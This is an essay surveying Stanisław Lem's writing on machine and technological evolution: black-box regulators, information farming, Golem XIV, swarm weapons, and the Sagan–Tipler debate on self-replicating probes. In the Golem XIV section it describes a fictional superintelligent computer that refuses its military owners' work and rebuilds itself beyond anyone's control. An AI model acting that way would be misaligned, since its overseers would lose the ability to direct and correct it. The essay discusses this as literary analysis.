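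These individual aims don't form an overall plan. Farming took many generations to develop, and nobody in the Stone Age decided to invent it. Nobody planned the direction of technology before or after the Industrial Revolution, either. Lem asks, "Does technology cause us, or do we cause it?" His answer is close to Butler's picture of a market in which owners choose machines without anyone choosing the overall outcome.

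*Indecision and Splendid Excess* (2013), an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, argues that Lem never settles exactly how technology and biology are related, and that this is a strength of the book. Antikythera's *Existential Technologies* similarly describes his two evolutions as parallel, overlapping and diverging in different places. The indecision keeps Lem from forcing his examples into a single scheme, but it also makes the comparison hard to use, because a reader can't tell which facts about living things should hold for machines. Which ones do depends on what machines inherit and from what.

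### What a car inherits

People pass a car's design from one model to the next, along with their tools and habits for making it, because cars don't build other cars. A generation is one revision of the design, and the population is all the rival designs in production. Understood this way, technology can meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, because designs differ, buyers prefer some of them, and manufacturers repeat what sold.

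Lem invented a game to explain heredity, and it shows where the comparison between technology and biological evolution fails. Each child in a group gets a packet containing a cape in some shade of grey and a set of instructions. The children put on their capes and run along a dark grey hallway while a marksman outside the window shoots peas at them. Those he misses put everything back in the packet and hand it to a child in the next group. After several rounds, only capes that match the walls are left. The runners also learn to keep low, but the packet doesn't carry this knowledge, so every group has to learn it again. Spotted capes sent by mistake from the factory represent a mutation, and the marksman soon eliminates them unless the hallway is given spotted wallpaper.

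The game becomes one about technology if the runners can write notes to put in the packet and can copy the best of one another's capes. Both changes make evolution much faster. Suppose 100 workshops of equal size build carts, and one has a better wheel. If the wheel spreads only because its maker's output grows 10% faster each year than everybody else's, it will be on half of all new carts after 48 years, by the same arithmetic as before. If instead each workshop with the wheel has one new imitator every year, 64 workshops will have it after six years.

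Copying can also combine separate branches of technology, whereas a bird can't acquire gills from a fish. Karl Benz's first car, in 1885, combined a gas engine with wire wheels like a bicycle's. Abandoned designs can also return. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900, had almost vanished by the 1930s, and went back into mass production about eighty years later. Technical knowledge can still be lost, however. Lem gives the example of Indian ironworkers whose methods other people had to rediscover in the twentieth century.

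Technology therefore has inheritance and selection, but its lines of descent are tangled, and people do all the copying. Lem writes that technical evolution is not "people-free", at least for now, though his own proposals would give people a smaller part in it.

### Regulators that nobody understands

Lem expected science to produce more information than scientists could handle. One solution he proposed was the "black box", a device that turns inputs into outputs without its user knowing how. The human body is already one, since a man can jump over a ditch without being able to write down any of the mathematics involved. Ordinary machines are black boxes to most of their users, but somebody understands them, whereas Lem wanted regulators that not even their builders would understand.

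One approach to building a regulator was to start with material that already behaves in complicated ways. Lem describes an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled water creatures, in which the strength of a magnetic field is the input and the creatures' movements in response are the output. He admits that nobody knew what such a device would be good for. He also doesn't expect engineers to get a useful regulator by running evolution again, since that would probably take at least hundreds of thousands of years.

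Lem's best argument about black boxes is a warning about one that runs a country's economy and has the task of keeping living standards steady. Rising population threatens those standards. The machine detects that births fall where people use a certain drug against tooth decay, so it recommends wider use of the drug. Its human advisers test the drug on animals, find no effect on fertility, and agree. The tests miss the effect because the drug causes a mutation that reduces fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which comes from a baldness remedy that the animals don't take. Lem suggests that a century later the country might be prosperous, but every sixth child might grow a short tail.

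Lem's regulator fully discloses its plans, as required, and people can veto them, but both safeguards fail because neither the machine nor the advisers can predict what a plan will do. Cookling's crabs went wrong because winning metal was a poor test of a weapon, whereas the regulator passes a sensible test but does harm through something that nobody thought to measure. Lem concludes that black boxes should help scientists experiment and that people should make the decisions.

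That conclusion fits awkwardly with *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a study of Lem's philosophy, which interprets *Summa* as a liberal utopia based on the belief that science can solve all human problems. This interpretation suits Lem's hopes for redesigning the human body better than the story of the drug.

### Growing a theory in a tank

Lem's most detailed proposal is "information farming", which would grow scientific theories much as a farmer grows crops. It would work like this:

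1. Scientists choose a kind of event, such as five bodies moving under one another's gravity, and collect the first data in the usual way.
2. Chemists put several trillion large molecules into a fluid. The molecules grow by picking up material, and each stage of growth stands for a state of the real bodies.
3. A device called a "sieve" observes the real bodies and releases particles whose structure records their present state.
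4. These particles stick to the molecules that have reached the matching stage, rather as antibodies stick to their targets. The sieve keeps those molecules and removes the rest.
5. The remaining molecules continue to grow and meet another sieve, and then another, until the only ones left have matched the whole course of events.
6. After doing this for many events of the same kind, the scientists start a second set of molecules, which model the first set and leave out some of the detail. Molecules that leave out something important make wrong predictions, and the sieves remove them. If the survivors are practically identical, they amount to a general theory.

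In nature, the organisms best adapted to their surroundings survive, whereas on the farm, Lem writes, "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives". The process is closer to breeding than to natural selection, since people decide what the molecules have to match.

For the proposal to work, chemists must be able to make a molecule whose growth represents something as different from it as a planet's path, and the growth must keep pace with the planet. The sieve must be able to translate observations into the same chemical code. People must also know beforehand which features of the event are worth recording, and the molecules' early growth must be roughly correct.

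This last assumption matters most, because the molecules in the first five steps don't reproduce. The sieves only sort them. Suppose there are a trillion molecules, and each sieve can tell ten states apart. If the molecules respond at random, each sieve will remove about nine out of ten, and after twelve sieves about one will be left. Its twelve correct responses will have been luck, and its chance of being correct the next time will still be one in ten.

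Lem saw the same difficulty in the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's idea of filtering discoveries out of random noise. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the binomial theorem in code several hundred thousand times a second. Lem replied that they also spell out billions of meaningless things, and he chose to start with less variety and more order.

Reproduction would help more. If the survivors of each sieve made slightly altered copies of themselves, the tank would refill with variations on what had worked so far, and partial successes could accumulate. Lem begins by saying that pieces of information should cross-breed and mutate, but his procedure includes no step that makes them do so. He does suggest that the molecules might pass on what they acquire during growth, as the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed animals did. Lem did not expect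 any of this to happen soon, and compares himself to a man who taught dragon fighting to a pupil who could never find a dragon.

Even a successful farm would give scientists a theory that nobody had worked out. Lem hoped to translate it into a language people could read. His novel *The Investigation* (1959) shows what might happen if people couldn't read it. As Jarzębski recounts, a statistician in the novel correctly predicts when and where corpses will next disappear from graveyards, but can't explain the disappearances.

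Lem anticipated machines whose makers can't fully explain their results. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits him with anticipating deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, because he expected thinking machines to evolve instead of being designed. But training normally takes a single network and calculates which small change to each of its adjustable numbers would reduce its errors, so unlike evolution, it needs neither random mutations nor a population of competing networks.

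### Evolution as a bad engineer

Lem proposes borrowing evolution's methods, but he spends much of the last chapter of *Summa Technologiae*, "A Lampoon of Evolution", criticizing its results. In *Evolution is not all that*, Zylinska (2013) points out that he was more than two decades ahead of the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of evolution as a blind watchmaker.

Most of the complaints are about evolution's lack of foresight. When the heart contracts, it squeezes the vessels that feed it and cuts its own blood supply just when it needs blood most. An electromagnetic pump pushing magnetic blood cells would avoid this, but the heart and the blood would have to change together, because neither change would be useful alone. Evolution also cannot reuse an old solution. It solved the problem of worn-out teeth long ago in sharks and rodents, yet old people still lose theirs. Lem compares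 the arrival of great novelties to a shipwreck in which the survivors open a container in the lifeboat and find either fresh water or hydrochloric acid.

Biologists have since answered some of Lem's complaints about evolution, though his remarks about hearts and teeth hold up better. Lem thought that evolution could never produce a wheel, because a partly finished wheel is useless. In the 1970s, researchers showed that many bacteria swim by using a tiny rotary motor to spin a long filament. Bacteria also pass genes to other species, so some of their adaptations do spread. Differences between people's proteins make transplants difficult, as Lem complains, but they also make it harder for one germ to get past everybody's defences.

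The same complaints would apply to machines that evolve by copying error, such as Anderson's rafts. Lem proposed planned redesign instead. He says he isn't lampooning evolution "for real" and only wants human designers to avoid its mistakes.

Lem meant this to include redesigning people, which he called autoevolution. In an imaginary debate, an opponent says that making robots our successors would be collective suicide. The supporter of autoevolution admits he has much the same objection, but thinks the change is coming anyway and hopes it will turn out well. Lem had already described such a change going wrong in *Eden*, where, according to Jarzębski, the planet's hidden rulers try to breed a better population, fail, and decide that the faulty results must die.

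### A machine that rebuilds itself

Lem later had a machine make this side of the argument. "Golem XIV" first appeared in 1973 in *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection of introductions to books that don't exist, and he enlarged it into a separate book in 1981. Marc E. Heine's English translation followed in 1984. In the story, the American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy. Golem XIV has no interest in military supremacy and won't cooperate, so the army gives up on it. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lecturing to scientists.

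In *Summa*, Lem had written that future machines might be cleverer than their designers but that "'cleverer' does not yet mean 'rebellious'". Golem fits the remark quite well, because it finds its owners' war uninteresting but doesn't fight them or try to rule them.

The first lecture in *Golem XIV* is about evolution. Golem tells its audience that organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, an idea similar to the one Dawkins made famous three years later in *The Selfish Gene*. Golem also argues that new species come from errors in copying the code, and that organisms have become more complicated and less perfect. An alga gets its energy directly from sunlight, while an eagle has to catch animals that got theirs from food. This conclusion depends on treating the capture of energy as the measure of perfection. The eagle does better if the measure is mobility, since it can leave a pond that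 is drying up.

In the other lecture, which Lem added in 1981, Golem talks about itself. It says that minds occupy separate levels, and that no series of small improvements can take a mind from one level to the next. To move up, a mind has to rebuild itself without knowing beforehand what it will become or whether it will survive.

This is self-design, since Golem chooses its own alterations. None of Lewontin's conditions apply, because Golem is a single machine that leaves no offspring, so there is no population whose makeup could change. The number in its name refers to a series of earlier models, but people decided which machines to build next, and they wanted a strategist. The army has another advanced computer, Honest Annie, which doesn't speak to people, but two machines of different designs aren't a breeding population either.

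The gaps are far more dangerous for Golem because it has no population. If each rebuilding has a 90% chance of success, a single mind has only about a 35% chance of getting through ten of them. If a hundred minds tried independently, about 35 would get through, and the failures wouldn't end the experiment. Natural selection can work through blind steps because many individuals can fail without ending the process. Golem also has to take blind steps, even though it is far more intelligent than the people it lectures, and there are no other individuals to continue if it fails. Zylinska notes that Lem rejected the assumption that greater reason automatically brings greater skill in design, and Golem's predicament illustrates his point.

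Her introduction to *Summa* also reports that Jarzębski finds a logical weakness in Lem's belief that reason can develop without limit. *The Invincible* gives this objection some support, since the machines that win in it have no permanent intelligence. Golem is in an easier position than those machines, because it has no rivals for its energy and doesn't need to spend any of it on making copies. In the afterword Lem added in 1981, Golem has stopped speaking, and nobody can tell whether it has reached a higher level or destroyed itself in the attempt.

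## Weapons bred without human designers in Lem's late war writing

Golem XIV disappointed the army because it was too intelligent to care about winning wars. Ten years later, Lem (1983) described armies that avoid this problem by using weapons with about as much brain as an ant. The essay, *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, also called "The Upside-down Evolution", reviews an imaginary military history supposedly published in 2105. Lem claims that a Dr. R.G. lent him the volumes shortly before dying, and that the safest way to hide what he read is to publish it as science fiction.

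### Why the armies shrink

The imaginary historians begin with the nuclear arms race, in which each side builds every weapon it can because otherwise the other side will. The soldiers in "Second Variety" make the same excuse for the claws. As the weapons become faster and more complicated, the outcome of a war depends more and more on luck. For example, Lem says that a system with a million parts, each of which fails one time in a million, is certain to break down. The chance is actually about 63% on any one use, though it passes 99.9% after ten. Engineers normally find such faults in trial runs, which are impossible for a nuclear war.

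Spare parts help more than Lem allows. Suppose a system has a million parts, each of which fails one time in a million. If every part has a backup that fails independently, a part and its backup both fail one time in a trillion, and the whole system fails about one time in a million. Lem objects that the number of spares would become absurd, with a spaceship on a long flight needing fifty computers to vote on what to do. A better objection is that backups often fail for the same reason, as when every computer runs the same faulty program.

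The weapons also become too expensive. By Lem's figures, a warplane cost as much as a good car in the First World War, as much as thirty cars in the Second, and hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of the century. At that rate, each superpower could eventually afford only 20 to 25 new planes. The United States came close to this with the B-2 bomber, building 21 at about $2 billion each, including development. But air forces can also choose cheaper aircraft, and by 2024 there were about a thousand F-35 fighters, at roughly $100 million each.

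Meanwhile, the price of computing falls. In the essay, a genetically engineered bacterium grows circuits smaller than a fly's eggs, and a handful of these circuits costs no more than a handful of corn. Replacing the soldier becomes cheaper than buying him a better tank. At first, armies put the new circuits into unmanned tanks and artillery. Nuclear weapons then make it dangerous to field anything so large.

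Lem argues that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a thing must be to survive it. His evidence is the asteroid that struck the Earth 65 million years ago, which killed the dinosaurs but, he says, left at least 700,000 of some 750,000 insect species alive. His own account of the extinction doesn't support that rule. The large animals starved because dust blocked the sunlight and plants died, but a tank doesn't need food. Small size didn't guarantee survival either, since about nine-tenths of the species in one major group of microscopic marine plankton died out.

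Lem's better argument is that dispersed weapons are harder to destroy. A bomb that destroys everything within five kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres, would destroy a thousand tanks gathered there. If a billion tiny weapons were spread evenly over 10,000 square kilometres, the same bomb would destroy less than 1% of them, and destroying them all would take well over a hundred bombs.

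### Instinct instead of intelligence

A weapon that small has no room for a human mind, and Lem argues that it doesn't need one. Most human work takes skill, care, enterprise and a command of the situation, all of which he finds in insects. A digger wasp paralyses a cricket, digs a burrow, checks it for damp and ants, drags the cricket inside and lays an egg on it. Lem thinks the wasp may have enough nerve tissue to drive a truck to a distant city.

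The smallest insects support Lem. *Megaphragma*, a parasitic wasp about a fifth of a millimetre long, can fly and find the eggs it lives on with only about 7,400 nerve cells. Lem calls the change in weapons "upside-down" because life started small and grew larger, but this wasp evolved from larger ancestors, so the essay's title exaggerates the contrast with nature.

But the digger wasp is also a famous example of how limited instinct can be. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a wasp's cricket a short distance while she was inspecting her burrow. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He did this forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in, although wasps in another colony soon learned to. An enemy who discovered such a habit in a mechanical insect might use it to stop a whole army, much as O'Neill uses a pile of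 tungsten to start a war between factories.

Lem adds that intelligence can be a handicap in battle, because a soldier wants to live, while a bee will sting even though it dies. But an animal doesn't need intelligence to protect itself. The police machines in Lem's essay are modelled on the cockroach, which runs away at the slightest movement of the air.

### Synthetic insects

The new weapons are "synsects", short for synthetic insects. They include ceramic crustaceans, titanium worms that burrow before a nuclear attack and crawl out afterwards, and fliers that are plane, pilot and missile in one. Synsects fight as a "microarmy", in which a single synsect matters little.

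Some microarmies are autonomous. Like a swarm of locusts, they carry all their instructions with them and need no contact with headquarters. If a nuclear bomb makes a hole in the swarm, the hole closes. Others use what Lem calls telotropism, in which scattered parts approach from many directions and assemble at the target. His simplest example is a cloud of uranium or plutonium particles, too thin to tell from dust, that comes together as an atomic bomb when it arrives.

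This particular weapon would probably contaminate its target without destroying it, because the cloud would gather too slowly. A uranium bomb has to bring its pieces together in about a thousandth of a second, and a plutonium bomb has to do so much faster. Otherwise a stray neutron starts the chain reaction early, and the heat drives the metal apart before much of it has reacted.

Robohub, a robotics website, objects that Lem overlooks the limits on power and communication. Power is a serious problem for the fliers. By the figures used earlier for the flies of Regis III, a one-millimetre machine weighs a milligram and collects an average of 0.02 milliwatts from sunlight. If it needs 200 watts per kilogram to fly, which is modest for an insect, it uses 0.2 milliwatts in the air and can fly for little more than two hours a day. In 2019, engineers at Harvard flew a 259-milligram solar-powered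 robot without a wire. It stayed up for about half a second under lamps roughly three times as bright as sunlight.

### Who designs them

People design and build the first microarmies. In the second stage, "nonliving microdesigners" design new soldiers, test them in combat and send them to mass production. Success in combat therefore affects what the factories make next, a link that Dick left out of "Second Variety". For example, the microdesigners might send out 1,000 machines of each of ten designs. If one design destroyed 300 targets and none of the others destroyed more than 50, the factories would then make a million of the best one.

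Even so, this is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because a soldier that wins doesn't build copies of itself. Lem doesn't explain how the microdesigners come up with new designs. If they make random changes and keep whatever wins, they are breeding weapons. If they work out each improvement beforehand, they are doing ordinary engineering, with battle as the final test. Natural selection could begin if the microdesigners also varied and could build copies of themselves. Those whose soldiers protected them best would leave the most copies, but Lem doesn't take the story that far.

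People lose their place in the army because they can no longer understand it. A microarmy has as many interdependent kinds of machine as a natural habitat has species, and Lem says a whole university senate couldn't inspect one properly. Field marshals have to retire, and some of the unemployed officers join a terrorist underground, which the cockroach police crush.

### Attack or accident

Weapons that look like dust, pollen or gnats also make it hard to tell whether a war is going on. In Lem's twenty-first century, rain dissolves factory roofs, cattle fall ill and a hurricane wrecks a coast, and nobody can find out whether an enemy is responsible. Investigators can't question a captured synsect. Some governments stage disasters on their own territory and make them look artificial so that their citizens will blame another country.

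This undermines deterrence, which depends on knowing whom to punish. Suppose a country expects 20 natural disasters in a decade, and an enemy secretly causes two more that look the same. A total of 22 is well within normal variation, so it wouldn't reveal the attacks. Retaliating after every disaster would be wrong ten times out of eleven, while never retaliating would let the enemy attack unpunished.

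Treaties don't help either, because negotiators take longer to agree on a ban than engineers take to produce the next weapon. Lem compares the negotiators to people who finally ban Greek fire just as somebody invents gunpowder.

### The arms race on the Moon

*Peace on Earth* (Lem, 1994), a comic novel Lem wrote in the 1980s, repeats much of the essay and adds an attempted solution. Under a new Geneva Agreement, the world's governments disarm on Earth and move the arms race to the Moon. Each country has its own sector there, which nobody may visit, and computers in the sector improve its weapons. Sensors raise an alarm if even a metal ant crosses a border. To get its weapons back, a country has to ask the Lunar Agency, which runs the scheme, and the request would alert every other country.

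Governments know that their weapons are getting better but not how they compare with other countries' weapons. Under this "doctrine of ignorance", no country can count on winning, so none should start a war. Kirkus Reviews describes the intended result as a self-adjusting stalemate. But the doctrine might make war more likely. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which is stronger, and governments that can't compare their weapons may both expect to win.

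Each sector runs a small arms race between two main computers. One designs a weapon, the other looks for a way to destroy it, and the first then has to improve it. After a period the country sets in advance, the surviving designs go into production and fight real battles inside the sector. A longer period gives better weapons but leaves the country without any while it waits. The designs are planned, as in the essay's second stage, but here a rival computer is always looking for their faults.

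The director of the Lunar Agency says that nobody can predict the results. His staff ran identical programs on identical computers, and the weapons developed differently each time. Identical programs with identical inputs do the same thing, so these must have used random numbers or reacted to tiny differences in timing. He otherwise has a good case. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the same bacterium in identical conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster, but only one evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its flask, after more than 30,000 generations. A government could likewise expect its weapons to improve without knowing what they would become.

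The secrecy meant to keep the peace makes people fear an attack from the Moon. The Agency sends probes, which disappear, and then sends the space traveller Ijon Tichy, the novel's narrator. He is supposed to stay in orbit and operate robots by remote control, but he lands. A weapon cuts the connection between the two halves of his brain, and he returns with a pocketful of dust, unable to remember why he landed.

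Lax-Gugliborc, a professor who built one of Tichy's robots, later tells him what the dust is. Tiny particles formed in the wreckage of computers and weapons, and some of them lived on sunlight. Like the earliest bacteria, they only multiplied. Most varieties died out, while others began to cooperate. The remaining weapons programs then designed machines to destroy them, which left the varieties that were hardest to kill, as antibiotics do with germs. Eventually the particles, which the professor calls selenocytes, began to attack the weapons and ended the lunar arms race.

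This is natural selection, and the survivors are small and unintelligent, like the flies of Regis III. The account is weakest at the beginning, where the professor doesn't explain how broken circuits came to reproduce.

The dust escapes from the laboratories that are studying it and spreads around the world. It soon numbers a few trillion particles, which a million particles could reach in only about 22 doublings. At a certain concentration, they all become active and erase the software of every computer on Earth. Many bacteria also act only once they are numerous, but they respond to their immediate neighbours, so a simultaneous attack everywhere is hard to believe. The dust also gains nothing from the attack. The particles presumably keep a habit that was useful on the Moon, where computers made weapons against them. They don't harm living things, which they had never encountered.

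The Moon's isolation fails because the Agency breaks it to calm fears caused by secrecy. The alarms can detect a weapon crossing a border, but not dust in an astronaut's pocket. Kramer, an American agent, believes that a programmer altered the professor's robot to lure Tichy down to the surface. He also expects somebody to find a cure within a year, and governments then to start rebuilding their weapons. The New York Times Book Review called the novel "a belated parable of the cold war", which had ended by the time the English translation appeared.

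### Small drones since Lem

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw drones* (2026) presents the passage about synthetic insects as a prediction of drones. Lem was right that such weapons would be cheap and numerous. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of small drones, and one that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank worth millions. He also expected unreliable communications to make weapons more autonomous. Some drones in Ukraine can follow a target by themselves if jamming cuts off the operator, although others avoid jamming by trailing a long fibre-optic cable. In an American test in 2016, three Navy jets released 103 Perdix drones that flew as a swarm without a leader. But each drone was about 30 centimetres across, and they didn't combine into anything larger.

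Lem was wrong to think that instinct would be easier to build than intelligence. Computers learned to hold conversations and write programs before anybody could build a machine with the size and abilities of a wasp. The American military research agency DARPA paid for work on implanting microchips in living insects, which, as Scientific American's *Visions* explains, avoided the need to build something as complex as an insect. Roger Stahl's *Life is War* (2014) traces the wider public discussion of weapons based on living things to such projects in the early twenty-first century. Drone manufacturers in Ukraine change their models in response to soldiers' reports from combat, but people still decide what to build. That corresponds to Lem's first stage, and no country has announced that it has reached the second. A US Defense Department directive, updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons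 to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a human designer.

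## The Sagan–Tipler dispute over probes that copy themselves

The lunar dust in *Peace on Earth* covers the world by repeated doubling. In 1980 the American physicist Frank Tipler applied the same arithmetic to von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel to another star and build copies of themselves there. In his paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", he concluded that humanity is probably alone in the galaxy.

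In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why no extraterrestrials had visited Earth, a puzzle now known as the Fermi paradox. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that none have come because none exist. Hart was thinking of living colonists, but Tipler replaced them with machines, which don't need air or food and can settle on almost any asteroid.

### Tipler's argument

Robert Freitas's *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* describes how a self-copying probe might work. The probe lands on a rocky moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years building a factory, which then makes one copy of the original probe every 500 years.

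Tipler's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A civilisation that can send signals between the stars will eventually be able to build a von Neumann probe.
2. Launching a few probes is cheap enough that at least one such civilisation would do it.
3. The probes and their copies would reach every star in much less time than the galaxy has existed.
4. There is no such probe in the solar system.

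If all four are true, no civilisation of this kind arose in the galaxy early enough for its probes to get here. Tipler drew the stronger conclusion that there are no other civilisations. He put the combined chance of life, intelligence and radio technology arising on a suitable planet at no more than one in ten billion.

The premise about cost depends on the probes copying themselves. The builders pay for only the first few, and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species", as Tipler wrote in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*. According to an extract on the quotation site Quotewise, he thought present-day rockets could explore the galaxy in less than 300 million years, for an initial investment smaller than the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running that beacon for 300 years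 would cost about $2.6 billion.

Tipler gave a fuller estimate when he answered his critics in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of letters published in Physics Today in March 1982. His probe has a payload of 1,000 tons and travels at 30 kilometres a second. Launched from the outskirts of its home system, it needs a starting mass of about 10,000 tons for every ton of payload, nearly all of it fuel. He assumed that the fuel would cost as much as petrol and make up most of the total cost, which he put at $3 billion. A launch from the Earth's surface would cost ten times as much.

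The price and the travel time are not quite consistent. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe moving at 30 kilometres a second would take a billion years to cross it. The figure of 300 million years matches the speed of 100 kilometres a second that the astronomer Frank Drake attributed to Tipler, but a rocket's fuel requirement rises exponentially with its speed. Even the slow probes would have had time to cross the galaxy, though, because it is more than ten billion years old.

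Drake doubted that anybody would pay for a project whose results would arrive in 100,000 years. A probe that reported back within a century would have to travel at about a tenth of the speed of light, and he calculated that launching it would take as much energy as the United States produced in 100 years. Tipler replied that nuclear fusion could supply the energy. The fuel would cost $100 trillion at the prices of the time, but he expected the price of raw materials to keep falling relative to wages, bringing the cost down to $100 billion in 400 years.

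This answers the objection about money better than the one about patience. Another reader, Michael Gerver, thought the chance of any species spending $30 billion on a result 10,000 years away might be less than one in ten billion. In that case, every habitable planet could have intelligent life and none would have launched a probe. His number is a guess, but like Tipler's, it would explain the absence of probes. That absence shows that some step between a habitable planet and a launched probe is very rare, and Gerver suggested the rare step was funding the probe rather than the emergence of intelligent life.

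### Consuming the galaxy

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". They assumed much faster copying than Tipler did, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012). At that rate, the probes would by now have used up a noticeable share of the galaxy's raw materials. Sagan and Newman concluded that advanced civilisations understand this danger, decline to build such probes, and suppress any that others build.

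The growth is easy to calculate. Take a probe of 1,000 tonnes, or 10^9 grams, and let every probe build one copy per cycle. After n cycles, the probes together weigh 2^n × 10^9 grams. If the stars of the galaxy weigh 4 × 10^44 grams, the probes match them when

2^n = 4 × 10^35, which gives n ≈ 118.

At Freitas's rate of one copy every 500 years, this would take only 59,000 years.

No real population could keep up that pace. Light can't cross the galaxy in 59,000 years, and a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would travel only 590 light years in that time. Once the probes near the starting point had used everything within reach, only those at the edge could keep copying themselves, so their travel speed would limit growth. Most of the galaxy's stellar mass is hydrogen and helium inside stars, where a mining machine can't reach it. But the probes at the edge would still cross the galaxy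 in about ten million years, and those behind them could take apart every asteroid and small moon.

Exploration requires far fewer machines. About 37 doublings produce a probe for each of 100 billion stars, and together those probes would weigh about a ten-thousandth as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. Probes that stopped copying whenever they found another at the same star would do everything Tipler's argument requires without consuming the galaxy. Sagan and Newman's disaster would take another 81 doublings, which would happen only if the builders left out a stopping rule or the rule failed.

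Neither side's main calculation depends on mutation. Tipler's probes fill the galaxy as exact copies of one another, and exact copies would also consume it if they had no rule to stop copying themselves. Sagan and Newman cite mutation as a reason why even careful builders couldn't trust such a rule.

Freitas objected in 1983 that an undisturbed galaxy excludes only "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology". A civilisation that built a few probes and then stopped would leave little to see. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), he called it a sophism to infer from the absence of visitors that there are no other civilisations. Astronomers haven't searched most of the solar system closely enough to find a quiet machine on an asteroid, so Tipler's fourth premise is also uncertain.

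### Can everybody be prudent?

Sagan and Newman's explanation works only if almost nobody breaks the ban on self-copying probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, points out that human beings have never been united enough for such a ban, and that a few individuals might eventually be able to launch a probe on their own. Critics use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that depend on every civilisation making the same choice (*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, 2026).

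Prudent civilisations wouldn't need everybody's agreement if they could destroy the probes that reckless ones built. But a civilisation that built one guard ship a day would need about 270 million years to put one at each star in a galaxy of 100 billion. Guards that copied themselves could spread much faster, but they would be the kind of machine the civilisation wanted to prevent. If guards were everywhere, there should also be one in the solar system, and Tipler could ask why nobody has seen it.

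Sagan and Newman argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons. They therefore expected prudence from the civilisations that last long enough to colonise the galaxy, which would be those "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism" (quoted in Hanson 1998, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*).

This is also a selection argument, applied to civilisations instead of machines, and it is based only on survival. If 1,000 civilisations last a million years, and 999 stay at home while one settles a million stars, the typical civilisation is peaceful. But the expansionist one holds more than 99.9% of the occupied systems, so a visitor to the solar system would almost certainly come from it.

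Ellery (2022) judges in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the argument between Sagan and Tipler ended without a clear winner. Sagan relied on the Copernican principle, the assumption that the Earth is not special, and Tipler relied on the absence of any observed probes. Neither had evidence about how alien societies behave.

### Copying errors and Eigen's threshold

Several readers of *Physics Today* thought the probes would change over time. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, warned that they "will mutate, just as life does", because no template copies perfectly and cosmic rays would keep damaging the instructions. Altered probes might compete with their builders for raw materials or return to attack the home planet. He expected a careful society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light years) of home. He added that science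 fiction had been exploring such ideas for decades.

In another letter, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that probes would begin to eat one another. Like the sea rafts in Anderson's "Epilogue", a probe is a rich supply of refined metal. The builders could program probes to recognise and spare their own kind, but the Nadjs thought this safeguard would eventually fail, because a system that never made errors would need infinite energy.

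Tipler could defend his position by pointing to error correction, which doesn't have to be perfect and takes fairly little extra memory. Spare copies of a program work much like the spare parts in Lem's weapon systems. Suppose each bit in a probe's memory has a one-in-a-million chance of changing during a voyage. If the probe carries five copies of its program and takes a majority vote on each bit, the vote goes wrong only when at least three copies have changed in the same place. That happens about one time in 10^17, so using five times as much memory makes errors 100 billion times rarer.

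The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how accurate copying has to be. Let a program have L symbols, each with a chance u of changing when the machine copies it. A copy comes out exact with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). If exact copies leave s times as many descendants as faulty ones, selection can preserve the program only when s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, and therefore when

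L < ln(s) / u.

For a program of ten billion bits and an s of 10, u must stay below about 2.3 × 10^−10, or an average of 2.3 errors per copy. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage s. If faulty copies left one-millionth as many descendants as accurate ones, instead of one-tenth, the permitted error rate would rise only sixfold.

Length matters much more, since a program twice as long must be copied with half the error rate. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) derives the same inverse relation and reports that measurements on RNA viruses agree with it. According to *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025), high mutation rates would have limited the molecules of the earliest life to about 100 units, far too few to encode an enzyme that corrects errors. Engineers don't face this problem, because they can build error correction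 into a probe before it makes its first copy.

Modern hard drives are already more reliable than the threshold requires. Manufacturers typically promise no more than one unreadable bit in 10^14 or 10^15. A probe could also compute a checksum of its program, compare it with a stored value, and try again if they differ.

But an error rate below Eigen's threshold allows a program to survive without keeping it unchanged. Selection can then preserve useful instructions and also spread useful mutations, so a probe that meets Eigen's condition may be well suited to evolving. Builders who want no evolution need a much stricter standard that accounts for every copy their probes will ever make.

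For example, suppose that 1,000 of the ten billion bits control the rule for stopping, and that a change in any of them disables it. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies. With an error rate of 10^−10, which is well below the threshold, about 10,000 probes would lose the rule. With a rate of 10^−15, the expected number falls to 0.1, so the chance of producing even one is about 10%. Majority voting could make that chance negligible, as long as the voting equipment itself kept working.

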